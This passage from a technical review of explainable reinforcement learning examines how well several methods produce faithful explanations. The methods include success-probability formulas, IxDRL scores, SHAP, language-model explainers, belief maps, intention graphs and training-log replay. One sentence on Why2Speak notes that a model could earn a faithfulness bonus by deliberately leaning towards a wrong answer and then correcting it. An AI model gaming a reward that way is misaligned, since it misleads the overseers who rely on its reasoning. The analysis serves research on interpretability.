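Some tasks have no final reward to put into the formula. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task*, Ayala, Cruz and colleagues (2021) instead used the largest reward available in a single step. They trained nine agents to play Space Invaders. The Q-values for the six possible actions at the start of the game were between 6.85 and 7.15, and the formula turned them into probabilities between 67.8% and 68.8%.

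These results are consistent with a maximum reward of 30, the score for a ship in the top row. But the game also has a bonus ship worth 200, and using 200 as the maximum would lower the probabilities to about 27%. It is also unclear what the 68% refers to, since Ayala and colleagues report that all nine agents learned to destroy the whole swarm. They acknowledge that the percentages are too similar to explain why the agent preferred one action to another.

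Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter (2022), in *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, trained a simulated drone to find a mailbox in a 40-metre square. In one version the task ended when the drone found the mailbox, and in the other a new mailbox appeared. Some Q-values were negative, so they rescaled the values observed in each state to run from just above 0 to the maximum reward before applying the formula. In the version that ended, the formula gave a 97% probability of success for moving left near the bottom-right corner and 88% for moving right.

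Rescaling removes the negative numbers, but also the information about how well the agent is doing. If a drone's Q-values in some state were −99 and −100, rescaling would raise the −99 to almost the maximum reward and give that action a nearly 100% chance of success. Schroeter and colleagues concede that an agent that has failed to learn the task may still report high chances of success. Their printed equation also maps the lowest Q-value to 0, where the logarithm is undefined, so it appears to lack a small added constant.

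### Tasks with stages, and a racing car

In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) applied the memory count to a three-stage task. A spaceship on a 10 × 10 grid has to escape an area with black holes, collect a shield and then enter a wormhole. They trained the agent separately on each stage, with a separate table of success counts for each.

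One result shows how much exploration affects the count. From a square next to the black holes, the estimated chance of success for moving down was 60%, although a second move down is certain to complete the first stage. An agent that had stopped exploring would make both moves and escape every time. But the exploration rate was 0.7, which normally means that the agent moves at random 70% of the time. If random moves go in all four directions equally often, about 35% of the agent's moves after the first move down would take it into the black hole on either side.

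The tables also show 0% for moves off the edge of the grid, which the agent was not allowed to make. A reader can't distinguish these from moves into a black hole, which the agent made and which always failed.

Muñoz and colleagues averaged the three tables to get a figure for the whole mission. But the spaceship has to complete all three stages, so the three chances should be multiplied. If the chances were 90%, 80% and 50%, the average would be 73%, but the chance of completing the mission would be 36%. If the last stage were impossible and the others certain, the average would still be 67%.

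In *Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment*, Portugal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) studied a simulated racing car and replaced the second table with a neural network. They first trained the network on whether the car had completed the task, as in the original method, but its estimate stayed at 0.6 throughout training. They then trained it on discounted rewards and used a last layer that keeps the output between 0 and 1. The output no longer estimates the chance of finishing a lap, although it looks like a probability.

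After 500 training runs, the network gave an average of 75% and the formula 62%, again after rescaling. Portugal and colleagues interpret both figures as the chance of completing the task, but they don't report how often the car completed it. The second network used only about 7% more memory than the formula (51.66 GB compared with 48.48 GB, adding up readings taken every 40 runs).

### Later methods that learn the chance directly

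More recent work on robots mostly uses the idea behind the second table. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025) describes a robot planner that learns from both successful and failed attempts. Each run ends in either success, which earns a reward of 1, or failure, which earns 0. Rewards are not discounted, so the average total reward is the probability of success.

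*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trains a model on a single label per run, success or failure. The paper proves that the model can learn the chance of success at earlier moments by comparing each estimate with the next. A correct estimate equals the average of the estimates that follow it, so if the estimates tend to fall during a run, the early ones were too high.

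*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) uses undiscounted values for agents whose observations and actions are text. The difference between two actions' values is therefore the difference between their chances of success, which is what a user wants to know when asking why the agent did not do something else.

These results hold for exact values, which a trained network only approximates. *Will My Robot Achieve My Goals?* (Guyer and Dietterich, 2022) therefore corrects the estimates with data from further runs. The user sets a target for the agent's total reward by a certain time, and the agent raises an alert if its chance of meeting the target falls below a threshold. Suppose the agent's model puts the chance of missing the target at 30%. The method checks how often the result fell in the lowest 30% of the predicted range in runs that the model did not train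 on. If that happened in 40% of the runs, the method raises the estimated chance of missing the target to about 40%.

Guyer and Dietterich tested the method on StarCraft II and on managing an invasive species, and found that the corrected probabilities were well calibrated in both. Like other forms of conformal prediction, the method works only if new runs resemble past ones. Its guarantee also holds only for a fixed policy, and on average rather than in every situation.

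Another option is to show when the agent expects its rewards instead of combining them into one number. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) trains an agent to predict each of its next several rewards. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) does the same for other outcomes and can compare the action taken with alternatives. Either approach could distinguish the two cases for which the formula gives 54%. The sure route would show no reward for 20 steps and then the full amount, while the gamble would show 12% of the reward immediately.

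### Ease of understanding against accuracy

People rate percentages as more useful than Q-values. In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) recruited 228 people online and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who finished very quickly. Each participant saw eight robot actions, explained by either a Q-value or a percentage, and rated each explanation's usefulness from 0 to 10.

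| | Q-values | Percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 84 participants with little knowledge of machine learning | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| 22 participants with expert knowledge | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The gap among non-experts is large, but a Q-value is a weak baseline. The study does not show whether non-experts would prefer a percentage to a plain statement such as "this way is shorter". It also did not measure trust or test participants' understanding.

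The participants also could not judge whether the percentages were right. One explanation gave the robot arm a 55.1% chance of completing its task by moving right. With a Q-value of 0.237 and a total reward of 3, the formula subtracts 0.551 from 1 and gives 44.9%. The explanation therefore seems to have shown the amount subtracted instead of the result, but participants still rated it significantly above the middle of the scale.

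An inaccurate percentage can do more harm than a Q-value because a layperson will act on it. Someone who hears that a robot has a 54% chance of success may take over a task that the robot would have completed, or may let it attempt an action that fails seven times in eight. A designer who wants to show a percentage should train the estimate on successes and failures without discounting, then check it against runs with exploration switched off. If only Q-values are available and the task has a single final reward and little risk, the estimated number of steps to the goal is as easy to understand as a percentage and closer to what the Q-values measure.

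## Does the approach carry over to large neural networks?

An explanation layer can score a deep agent's behaviour moment by moment, but it loses most of the information about what the agent has and hasn't experienced. In the main experiments, the scores sorted an agent's runs into recognisable situations. The experiments did not test whether the scores predict failure or help people.

### Why counting visits stops working

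Visit counts mostly stay at 0 or 1 for agents that work from images. The Breakout agent, for example, receives four consecutive greyscale screen images of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, so the state is new whenever the ball moves by one pixel.

Tables built on such counts are misleading, even though they look normal. If the agent visited a state only once, that state has one recorded action, so its evenness is 0 and the explanation layer would report complete certainty, even for an agent that acts at random. The state also has only one recorded successor, which makes the outcome look fully predictable. It also counts as a local maximum if the value happened not to rise on the next step.

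The IxDRL toolkit, which Sequeira and Gervasio developed from their 2022 work with Hostetler, uses the outputs of the agent's networks instead of counts. It runs a trained agent many times from varied starting conditions and records the networks' outputs, the observation, the action and the reward at each time step. It then computes up to seven scores per step, averages them, and looks for groups and outliers.

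The toolkit uses only these test runs, so it cannot identify situations that the agent has rarely visited or has not visited for a long time. The familiarity score partly makes up for this, but only for agents that have several models of their environment.

### Which scores an algorithm can supply

| Type of algorithm | What its networks estimate | Scores it can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Probability of each action | Confidence; a substitute for riskiness |
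| Value-based | State values or Q-values | Value, goal conduciveness, incongruity; riskiness if it has Q-values |
| Distributional | Range of returns for each action | Stochasticity |
| Model-based | Next state and reward | Familiarity, if there are several models; stochasticity, if they predict distributions |

Many agents combine these types. An actor-critic agent, for example, has both action probabilities and state values, so it can supply five scores.

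An agent that learns its policy directly may have no Q-values for computing riskiness. The toolkit then computes riskiness from the gap between the two highest action probabilities, and Sequeira and Gervasio expect the result to resemble confidence. Sequeira and colleagues published average scores for seven groups of runs in the 2022 StarCraft experiment. Across those groups, confidence and riskiness have a correlation of 0.998, so an operator who sees both scores fall learns little more than from seeing one fall.

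Confidence is also hard to compare across the three agents. The hopping robot chooses continuous forces for its joints instead of picking from a list of actions, so the toolkit replaces evenness with another measure of spread. The Breakout agent learns only Q-values, so its confidence depends on the rule that converts them into probabilities.

### Three agents, 1,000 runs each

Sequeira and Gervasio tested the toolkit on three agents, and deliberately set up the training so that the agents would not become optimal:

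| | Breakout | Hopper | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Distributional Q-learning | Model-based, with soft actor-critic | V-trace, an actor-critic method |
| Observation | Four screen images | 11 positions and velocities | Map of 192 × 144 cells in three layers |
| Score variables | 6 | 10 | 13 |
| Performance | Mean reward 110 ± 143 | Mean reward 3,415 ± 105 | Main target destroyed in 36% of runs |
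| Average value score | Below 0 | Above 0.5 | Below 0 |
| Average confidence | Low | −0.8 | About 0 |

There can be more than seven variables because the toolkit computes confidence separately for each of the robot's three joints, and computes both confidence and riskiness for each of four StarCraft unit types.

In the StarCraft task, the agent must destroy a command centre at the far end of a map. It starts with infantry and can capture guarded buildings on the way. One type of building gives it tanks, and another gives it attack aircraft called Banshees. The aircraft are a big advantage because they can fly over obstacles and the command centre has no air defences.

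Sequeira and Gervasio attribute the hopping robot's high value score to its good performance. But the score is relative to each agent's own range of values, so we can't use it to rank agents. Suppose one agent's values range from 1 to 2 and are usually 1.9, while another's range from 0 to 100 and are usually 40. The first agent's typical score is 0.8 and the second's is −0.2, although the second expects far more reward.

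An exceptional run can also change every other run's score. If values range from 0 to 10, a value of 8 scores 0.6, but it drops to −0.6 if one more run reaches 40. This complicates live use, for which the scores were designed. An operator's display would have to take the range from earlier runs, and any new value outside that range would get a score beyond the ends of the scale.

### Grouping runs by their scores

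To find out whether the scores distinguish different situations, Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each score over each Breakout run, measured how far apart the runs' averages were, and grouped similar runs. A run here ends when the agent loses a life. A standard measure of how well the groups separate favoured 14 groups, but they chose five as easier to illustrate:

| What happens in the group | Runs | Lives left | Points | Length in steps |
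|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the game, little progress | 451 | 3.5 | 12 ± 13 | 248 ± 238 |
| Early in the game, good progress | 226 | 3.7 | 318 ± 29 | 2,879 ± 1,131 |
| Ball gets behind the wall and destroys it from above | 70 | 1 | 359 ± 0 | 740 ± 0 |
| Few bricks left, last lives lost | 190 | 0.3 | 29 ± 15 | 332 ± 181 |
| Few bricks left, ball lost on the right | 63 | 2 | 37 ± 0 | 166 ± 0 |

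The grouping used no information about points or lives, yet it separated good runs from bad ones and early stages of the game from late ones. The link to points is less surprising, because the groups differed mainly in value and stochasticity, and value is an estimate of future reward.

As the zeros in the table show, all 70 runs in the third group have the same points and length, as do all 63 in the last group. Each group is probably one sequence of play repeated many times. Grouping identical runs is an easy test, and the 1,000 runs are less varied than a reader might assume from their number.

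The third group also had the highest stochasticity, a score meant to measure chance in the environment. Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that while the ball bounced above the wall, the agent received different rewards in situations that looked the same to it. But if the play was identical in all 70 runs, the game involved no chance. The high score then came from the agent's failure to tell those situations apart, and better observations or more training might have reduced it.

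For StarCraft, Sequeira and colleagues compared the full sequences of scores, using a method that can match sequences unfolding at different speeds. The best division had eight groups, but one contained only a single run, so they used the second-best, which had seven. The main split was by which of two types of infantry the runs started with. The average value score was 0.00 and 0.04 in the two groups where the agent captured aircraft, and between −0.39 and −0.71 in the other five.

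The most useful finding for a designer is that the agent seems not to have learned what to do with tanks. In the three groups where it obtained them, its confidence averaged between −0.25 and −0.37, and afterwards its tanks or its whole force mostly wandered around. This gap would not be visible from its overall success rate of 36%.

People found these patterns by watching replays after the runs had ended. Neither paper tests whether the scores early in a run predict how it will end. A test could use the scores at step 50 to rank new runs by their chance of success, then compare that ranking with one based on a simple fact, such as whether the agent has aircraft.

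### Tracing a score to features of the scene

An operator can see from a sudden change in a score when to look, but not what to look at. To help find out, Sequeira and Gervasio used SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features. Each feature's share is its average effect on the prediction over every order in which the features could be revealed.

Suppose a model predicts the StarCraft agent's value score from two features, whether the agent has aircraft and whether it is near the command centre. The average prediction is −0.4. It rises to 0 if we know only that the agent has aircraft, to −0.2 if we know only that the agent is near the command centre, and to 0.6 if we know both.

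| Order | Share for aircraft | Share for nearness |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft first | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nearness first | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The two SHAP values add up to 1.0, the difference between the prediction of 0.6 and the average prediction of −0.4. The order in which the features are added matters because nearness is worth more to an agent with aircraft. Averaging over both orders splits this joint effect equally between the two features.

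The analysis used 529 features, including distances, the health of both forces and the orders given to each type of unit. Sequeira and Gervasio trained a separate model, made up of many small decision trees, to predict each score from these features. The most important features for predicting value included the distance to the command centre and the health of both forces.

The models for goal conduciveness and incongruity predicted too poorly to use, which is a serious gap because those two scores are the ones meant to flag unexpected events. The other models' measured accuracy may be too high. The test data was a random 20% of time steps, so a model could be tested on a moment almost identical to one it had trained on from the same run.

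In one run, the agent's normally high confidence in its orders to the Banshees dropped suddenly at about step 85. The replay showed that the aircraft had stopped attacking the command centre and turned away, while the ground troops had started fighting enemy infantry. The SHAP values highlighted features that describe the same events. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that the aircraft had to help the ground troops. They suggest keeping ground troops out of fights once the agent has aircraft, or retraining the agent with a different reward, but they tried neither.

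Several of those features describe the agent's own behaviour, so the SHAP values partly show what the agent was doing when its confidence fell rather than what made it fall. They also explain the separate model's predictions, not the agent's network.

### Tools that answer in words

The toolkit produces charts, and Sequeira and Gervasio say it is meant for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning. Since 2025, other researchers have used language models to make such analyses accessible to more people. Most of these tools describe the agent's behaviour from recorded situations and actions, without using its values or confidence.

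In *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) use the language model only to turn a question such as "when will you do this?" into a database query over about 10,000 recorded time steps. Ordinary code then groups the matching situations and fills in a sentence template. They also tried having three language models write the text, but all three left out some of the information.

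To measure accuracy, Terra and colleagues turn the explanations back into rules and check how often the rules choose the agent's action. Across four tasks, the average was 75% when each feature could only be low or high, and 80% with five levels. On a task where a car must climb a hill, it was 92%, but a car controlled by the rules reached the top in only some runs; a few wrong actions can be enough to fail. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the explanations were tested on the same recordings used to write them.

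Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, use one language model to choose an analysis tool and another to describe the resulting chart. One tool applies a version of SHAP directly to the agent's policy network, without the separate model. On 90 questions about an agent that controls water levels in four linked tanks, the best language model chose the right type of analysis 97.5% of the time, and the weakest 85%. These percentages don't measure whether the answers were right, and Kim and colleagues assessed the explanations only by reading examples.

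A language model that explains an agent's behavior from raw records may rely on prior assumptions instead of the records. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated search-and-rescue task. The test used moments when an agent's move fitted both a strategy of exploring every room before clearing rubble and a strategy of clearing rubble on sight. When the agent was exploring, GPT-4 never identified the strategy from samples of the agent's states and actions, because it assumed that the agent's goal was to clear rubble.

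Their solution is to train a decision tree to imitate the agent and give the language model only the branch that led to the current action. GPT-4 then identified the strategy in 90% of the same cases, but the specific goal in only 35%. Each figure comes from 20 examples. The results may not extend to agents like the one that plays Breakout, because the agents tested followed hand-written rules, so that the right answers were known, and the method can't yet work from images.

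*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead gives a language model descriptions of 50 complete runs and asks it to summarize the agent's strategy. The model's summaries of six trained agents in small grid worlds were compared with summaries by human experts, three per agent. The model's summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, and the experts accepted 82% of the model's points, with partial matches counting as half. The experts had watched only about two minutes of video, so they may have rejected some points that were true. But all of them rejected a statement that one agent "frequently checks for walls", and a log of observations and actions could hardly show whether an agent was checking for walls.

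A language model can also run experiments. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), it can remove a vehicle from a driving simulation or make one turn, then see how the others react. Explanations from all five language models scored higher for correctness with the simulator, by 0.23 to 0.64 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The vehicles used planning algorithms, not trained networks, and another language model did the scoring. For the models with the simulator, Gyevnár and colleagues reported the best explanation from up to ten rounds, chosen partly by its correctness score. The models without it had one attempt, so some of the improvement may come from picking the best of several tries.

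## Do the reports give the agent's reasons?

An agent's records can show which values led to an action. They can show what future those values represented only if the explanation layer tracked it during training. Otherwise, a report can contain an account that fits the behaviour, which may predict the agent's actions well without giving the reason for them.

### Three answers to "why did you do that?"

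Suppose someone asks why the corridor robot went right in room 1. One answer is the cause in its computation. The Q-value was 8.1 for right and 7.29 for left, and the robot picks the action with the higher value. Another answer is the outcome it was trying to achieve, which is reaching the dock. A person could also say that the robot gets as far as it can from the left-hand wall. This story predicts every move of the trained robot, although its training never rewarded distance from the wall.

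The SRI tables can give the cause of a Q-learning agent's choice, because they contain the numbers that decide it. Those numbers can't be traced back to particular experiences, because counts and averages don't preserve the order of events. In a neural network, the Q-values are only the last step of a long computation, so quoting them explains less. The outcome the agent intended is hard to obtain even with a small table.

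### Why Q-values don't identify the expected future

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) argue that nobody can reliably work out from an agent's learned values which future it expected. Their theorem covers value-based agents in any task with more than one optimal policy. They prove it with a counterexample that has no randomness or discounting.

For example, a robot might start in a hall with an upper and a lower door. Each door leads to a room with two exits, and leaving through an exit ends the run. In the upper room, the upper exit gives a reward of 2 and the lower exit gives 1. In the lower room, the rewards are the other way round. A fully trained robot has a Q-value of 2 for each door, so the value of the hall is also 2. The robot could get this reward by going up twice or down twice. These routes end in different places, and the hall's value doesn't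 show which one the robot will take.

The theorem is worded more strongly than this proof supports. Someone with the whole Q-table and a floor plan could see that the upper door leads to the upper exit, because that exit has the higher Q-value in the upper room. The only thing they wouldn't know is how the robot breaks the tie. The ambiguity is more serious when the explanation layer doesn't know where actions led during training. A door to a guaranteed reward of 2 then looks the same as a door to a reward of 4 half the time and 0 otherwise.

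The SRI explanation layer estimates where actions lead, so it can trace a likely route forward. But that route may differ from the one the agent's values are based on. Yau and colleagues note that this can happen if the environment is random, test conditions differ from training, or the agent learns from an unrepresentative set of stored experiences.

### Belief maps

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. For each state and action, a belief map H(s,a) lists how often the agent should later take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Whenever the agent updates a Q-value, it also updates the map:

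new H(s,a) = H(s,a) + α × [1(s,a) + γH(s′,a*) − H(s,a)]

Here α is the learning rate, 1(s,a) is a table with 1 for the current state and action and 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q-value in the next state. This is the Q-learning update with the reward replaced by a visit.

For room 1 of the original corridor, the finished maps would be:

| Later step | Reward | Visits if the robot goes right | Visits if the robot goes left |
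|---|---|---|---|
| Left in room 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right in room 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Right in room 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Right in room 3 | 10 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Sum of visits × rewards | | 8.1 | 7.29 |

The last row gives the two Q-values, and the rows above it show that both come from the step onto the dock. In the other corridor with the same Q-value, where the next room gave a reward of 8.1 and ended the run, the map would contain a single visit.

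Comparing the columns answers a contrastive question about why the agent did one thing and not another. For example, if the question is why the robot didn't go left, the answer is that it would have reached the same dock one step later.

The maps also avoid the problem that local maxima had with rewards for progress. The belief map for room 1 would not change, because the robot takes the same steps. Multiplying the visits for going right by the new rewards of 2.7, 2.4 and 4 still gives a total of 8.1.

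Yau and colleagues prove that the map, multiplied by the rewards, always matches the Q-value if both start at zero and each reward depends only on the state and action. Each update moves the map and the Q-value the same fraction of the way towards their targets. The map's target, multiplied by the rewards, is the current reward plus the discounted next Q-value, which is also the Q-value's target. So if the two match before an update, they also match after it.

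The match holds even when the agent's estimates are poor. After the corridor robot's second training run, its map for going right in room 2 would contain 0.225 visits to the final step. Multiplied by 10, this equals the robot's Q-value at that point, 2.25. Yau and colleagues use this property to diagnose a blackjack agent that they trained on a small, fixed set of recorded games. Its map gave too much weight to going bust, which explained why it stopped taking cards early. Simulating the game forward would have shown the real odds but not the reason for the agent's caution.

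In Taxi, a game in which the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, the maps for the two best actions sometimes showed different but equally good routes. In another case, the second-best action would have left the taxi where it was.

The guarantee doesn't cover agents whose Q-values start above zero, such as two of the three Frogger agents. The map can't account for all of the Q-value until further training removes the effect of the starting values. The guarantee doesn't cover deep networks either, because they start with random weights, so the map doesn't match the Q-values at the first step. A second network can learn an approximate map, but Yau and colleagues warn that this map may misrepresent the agent's intention and lead someone to make a harmful correction.

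The size of the maps is another obstacle. Taxi has 500 states and six actions, so its Q-table has 3,000 entries, but a full set of maps has 9 million. Yau and colleagues suggest mapping a few concepts, such as whether a chess move will lead to a pinned piece, instead of every state.

Even an exact map is a record kept separately from the agent, so deleting it would not change the agent's actions. The map shows which expected rewards make up a value, but not how a network computes that value.

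### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Outsiders often have no access to an agent's training or values. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to infer the agent's intentions from recorded behaviour instead. A person first chooses simple statements that describe a situation, such as "the agent is holding soup". The method then records how often the agent takes each action in each situation and which situations follow. The result is a graph of situations joined by probabilities.

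The person also proposes desires the agent might have. A desire consists of a set of situations and an action to take in them, such as handing over soup at the counter. The agent's intention to fulfil a desire is the probability that it will do so from its current situation:

intention = sum over all routes of P(route) × P(desired action at the end)

Suppose an agent standing at the counter with soup eventually delivers it 90% of the time. The intention there is 0.9. If the agent is one step away and has an 80% chance of walking to the counter, but otherwise never delivers the soup, the intention is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The person also sets a commitment threshold, the lowest probability that counts as an intention. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent intends to deliver the soup in both situations. With a threshold of 0.8, it has that intention only at the counter.

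The graph can then answer three questions:

- **What do you intend to do?** The answer lists every desire above the threshold.
- **How will you do it?** The answer repeatedly moves to the next situation with the highest intention until the agent can fulfil the desire. Because this route may be unlikely, a second version samples routes at random and includes failures.
- **Why did you take this action?** The answer gives the expected change in intention. Walking to the counter raises it from 0.72 to 0.9, so the action serves the desire to deliver soup. If an action lowers the expected intention but has some chance of raising it, the answer can present it as a gamble.

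This method cannot answer "why not" questions. If the agent rarely or never took the alternative action, the graph has little or no data on what would have followed.

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tested the method on Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver onion soup together. They proposed three desires: starting to cook, adding an onion to a pot already in use, and delivering soup. They measured how much of the time the agent had at least one intention, and how likely it was to fulfil the intentions attributed to it. Raising the threshold makes fulfilment more likely but leaves more behaviour unexplained.

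With a threshold of 0.5, one agent had an intention 77% of the time and an estimated 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, the agents that specialized in delivering soup had an intention only 15% of the time. The chance of fulfilment comes from the same graph as the intentions, so it isn't an independent test. Even an agent that had no goals and acted at random scored well on it, because in a few situations random moves soon led to a desired action. These situations made up less than 0.1% of its time, so a reader needs to know both how often an agent has an intention and how likely it is to fulfil it.

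The main argument for attributing intentions is that it helps people predict and debug an agent they can't inspect. In one Overcooked run, the graph showed no intention for about 80 steps. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues checked and found that the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner didn't pass. Later in the run, the agent stood at the delivery counter with soup in its hands and kept trying to pick up an onion. This situation wasn't in the graph, and the agent had probably never learned to handle it.

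The argument against this view is that the observer supplies the desires, which may not match anything that drives the agent. Someone watching the CoinRun agent in its training levels could have proposed a desire to collect the coin. The agent would have fulfilled that desire repeatedly during training, but it ignored the coin once testers moved it.

One of the Overcooked results shows a similar gap. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the graph choose actions in place of an agent that scored about 108. The graph scored zero when the description of the situation left out the partner's position, and matched the agent's score when the position was included. But the intention measures hardly differed between the two descriptions, so good results on those measures don't show that the graph contains what the agent responds to.

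### Causal models and experiential explanations

Other methods learn an extra model during training to answer "why not" questions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) starts with a hand-drawn graph of which quantities in a game affect which others. In their version of StarCraft II, workers allow the agent to build supply depots, which together with barracks allow it to build an army, and the army destroys enemy units and buildings. The method uses the agent's experience to learn an equation for how each action changes each quantity.

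To explain why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks, the method compares the chains of effects that start from the two actions and reports only the differences. In the published example, the agent has one depot, and the best number according to the model is three. The explanation is that the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

Madumal and colleagues checked their models by using them to predict the agent's next action. Accuracy in six tasks ranged from about 56% for a simulated walking robot to 95% for StarCraft. But the equations describe how actions affect the game, and the agent doesn't use them to choose what to do. Two agents that built a depot in the same situation for different reasons would get much the same explanation.

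Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep the sources of reward apart. Alongside the agent, they train an influence predictor for each source, such as a goal or a dangerous object:

influence(s,a) = size of this source's reward + γ × highest influence in the next state

When a user asks why the agent didn't go up, the method simulates the agent's own route and one that starts by going up, then compares the influences along the two routes. A typical answer is that going up would take the agent through an area near dangerous blue objects.

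The formula uses the highest influence in the next state even when the source is a danger, so it measures how strongly the danger would count if the agent headed straight for it. With a discount factor of 0.9, a square two moves from an object that takes away 1 point gets an influence of 0.9, even if the agent never goes near the object. If the agent never slips, a nearby danger can leave the value of a route unchanged. The answer would then mention a danger that had no effect on the choice.

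Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested faithfulness, meaning how well an explanation matches what produced the behaviour. They subtracted each action's negative influences from its positive ones and picked the action with the highest result. This matched the agent's action in 72% of cases, and in 83% of cases where at least one influence was strong. A classifier trained on the influences predicted the agent's action in 76% of cases. In a more complex crafting game, the combined influences differed from the agent's value estimates by an average of 3.13% over nine runs.

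These figures measure agreement, as does the fidelity score in *ReShap* (2026), which is the share of states where a simpler model picks the same action as the agent. Agreement can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, such as the two goals that coincided in CoinRun's training levels. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same objection to some explanations of language models. Testing whether someone can reconstruct an internal state from its description can't distinguish between rival accounts of what that state does.

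Researchers also disagree on what to measure. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that the field lacks systematic, user-independent criteria for judging explanations.

### Changing what the explanation names

A stronger test is to change the thing that the explanation names and see whether the action changes. What counts as the right change depends on the kind of answer. For the corridor robot's move to the right in room 1, three changes would give different results:

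| Change | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the Q-value for right from 8.1 to 7 | The robot goes left | The Q-value caused the choice |
| Move the dock to the left of room 1 without retraining | The robot still goes right | The dock's current position has no effect |
| Delete the dock's reward from the training record and recompute the values | All Q-values are 0 | The reward in training caused the preference |

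"Because of the dock" is therefore true of the robot's training but false of what it responds to now.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, applied this kind of test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. They collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on such maps, and only three of these came with further experimental evidence.

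A test by Atrey and colleagues undermines saliency maps as evidence for the popular claim that agents playing Breakout learn to aim the ball at tunnels in the wall of bricks. The maps did highlight a tunnel, but when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighting weakened in one direction and strengthened in the other, so it seems to have depended on the tunnel's location. The test doesn't rule out that the agent aims at tunnels, because it measured the highlighting and not where the agent sent the ball.

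In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Replacing the score with random numbers made the agent play worse, while a steadily falling score did less harm. The highlighting looked much the same in every case, so it didn't show how the agent used the score.

An unsuitable change can make a test misleading. Blurring part of a screen may produce an image that could never occur in the game, and the network's response to it may be a poor guide to normal play. Moving a character may also change its distance from every enemy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which defines faithfulness for language models, therefore requires an explanation to predict the effects of changes of a kind that appeared in the model's training.

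For small tasks, *STACHE* (2025) systematically searches for the smallest change to a situation that makes an agent act differently, and for the surrounding situations in which its action stays the same. The results are exact because the search queries the agent itself. They identify what the agent's choice depends on, but not the outcome the choice is meant to achieve. As agents became competent, the range of situations that produced the same action stayed narrow for precise actions, such as picking up an object, and widened for general navigation.

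Tests of this kind can also serve as training signals. *Why2Speak* (2026) trains a model that writes out its reasoning before deciding whether to intervene. A correct decision earns a reward of 1, plus 0.3 if the model decides differently when its reasoning is cut short. This encourages decisions that depend on the written reasoning, but a model could also earn the bonus by first leaning towards a wrong answer and then correcting it.

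### Replaying training without an experience

In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trace an agent's decisions back to particular moments in its training. The agent drives a simulated car and keeps its Q-values in a table. They logged every update in order, so they could leave some out, replay the rest and compute the resulting table exactly.

Irfan and colleagues concentrated on bad experiences, such as collisions, leaving the road or failing to give way to a pedestrian. On the full route, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. It did not reach the goal from any of them when they removed the bad experiences of the last 1,200 training runs, or when they kept those experiences but removed the penalties. Bad experiences made up about 22% of the updates in these runs. They did not remove an equal number of ordinary updates for comparison, so the number of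 updates removed may account for part of the effect.

They then examined 47 decisions that came shortly before a failure of one of the altered agents. In each case, they searched for the smallest group of bad experiences that would change the original agent's choice. In 46 cases, they found a group that made it choose the altered agent's action, and in 25 a single experience was enough. In one, the agent steered left and braked because an earlier attempt to accelerate straight ahead had taken it off the road:

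| Training log | Lead of "left and brake" over "straight and accelerate" |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| Without the penalty for leaving the road | 0.48 |
| Without the whole experience | −1.49 |

The penalty accounts for most of the difference. Some preference remains without the penalty because the run still ends there, which cuts off any later reward.

The interesting result is how small the groups were. It isn't surprising that some group changed each choice, since removing all the bad experiences or penalties had already done so. The small sizes still need cautious interpretation, because many of the agent's choices on the full route were close. The typical gap between its two best actions was only 0.009, so a small edit could change which one it chose.

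Removing the same number of bad experiences at random from elsewhere never changed a decision, but this is expected with a tabular agent. A more demanding test was to remove ordinary experiences of the alternative action in the same state. This changed 6 of the 26 decisions for which such experiences existed, so the bad experiences weren't always the whole explanation. Also, a car that had never left the road would have explored differently afterwards, and replaying a fixed log can't show this.

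In a neural network, one update changes the values of many states, so removing one experience and replaying the log is no longer simple. Irfan and colleagues expect agents that use neural networks to need approximate methods and separate checks of those methods' accuracy.

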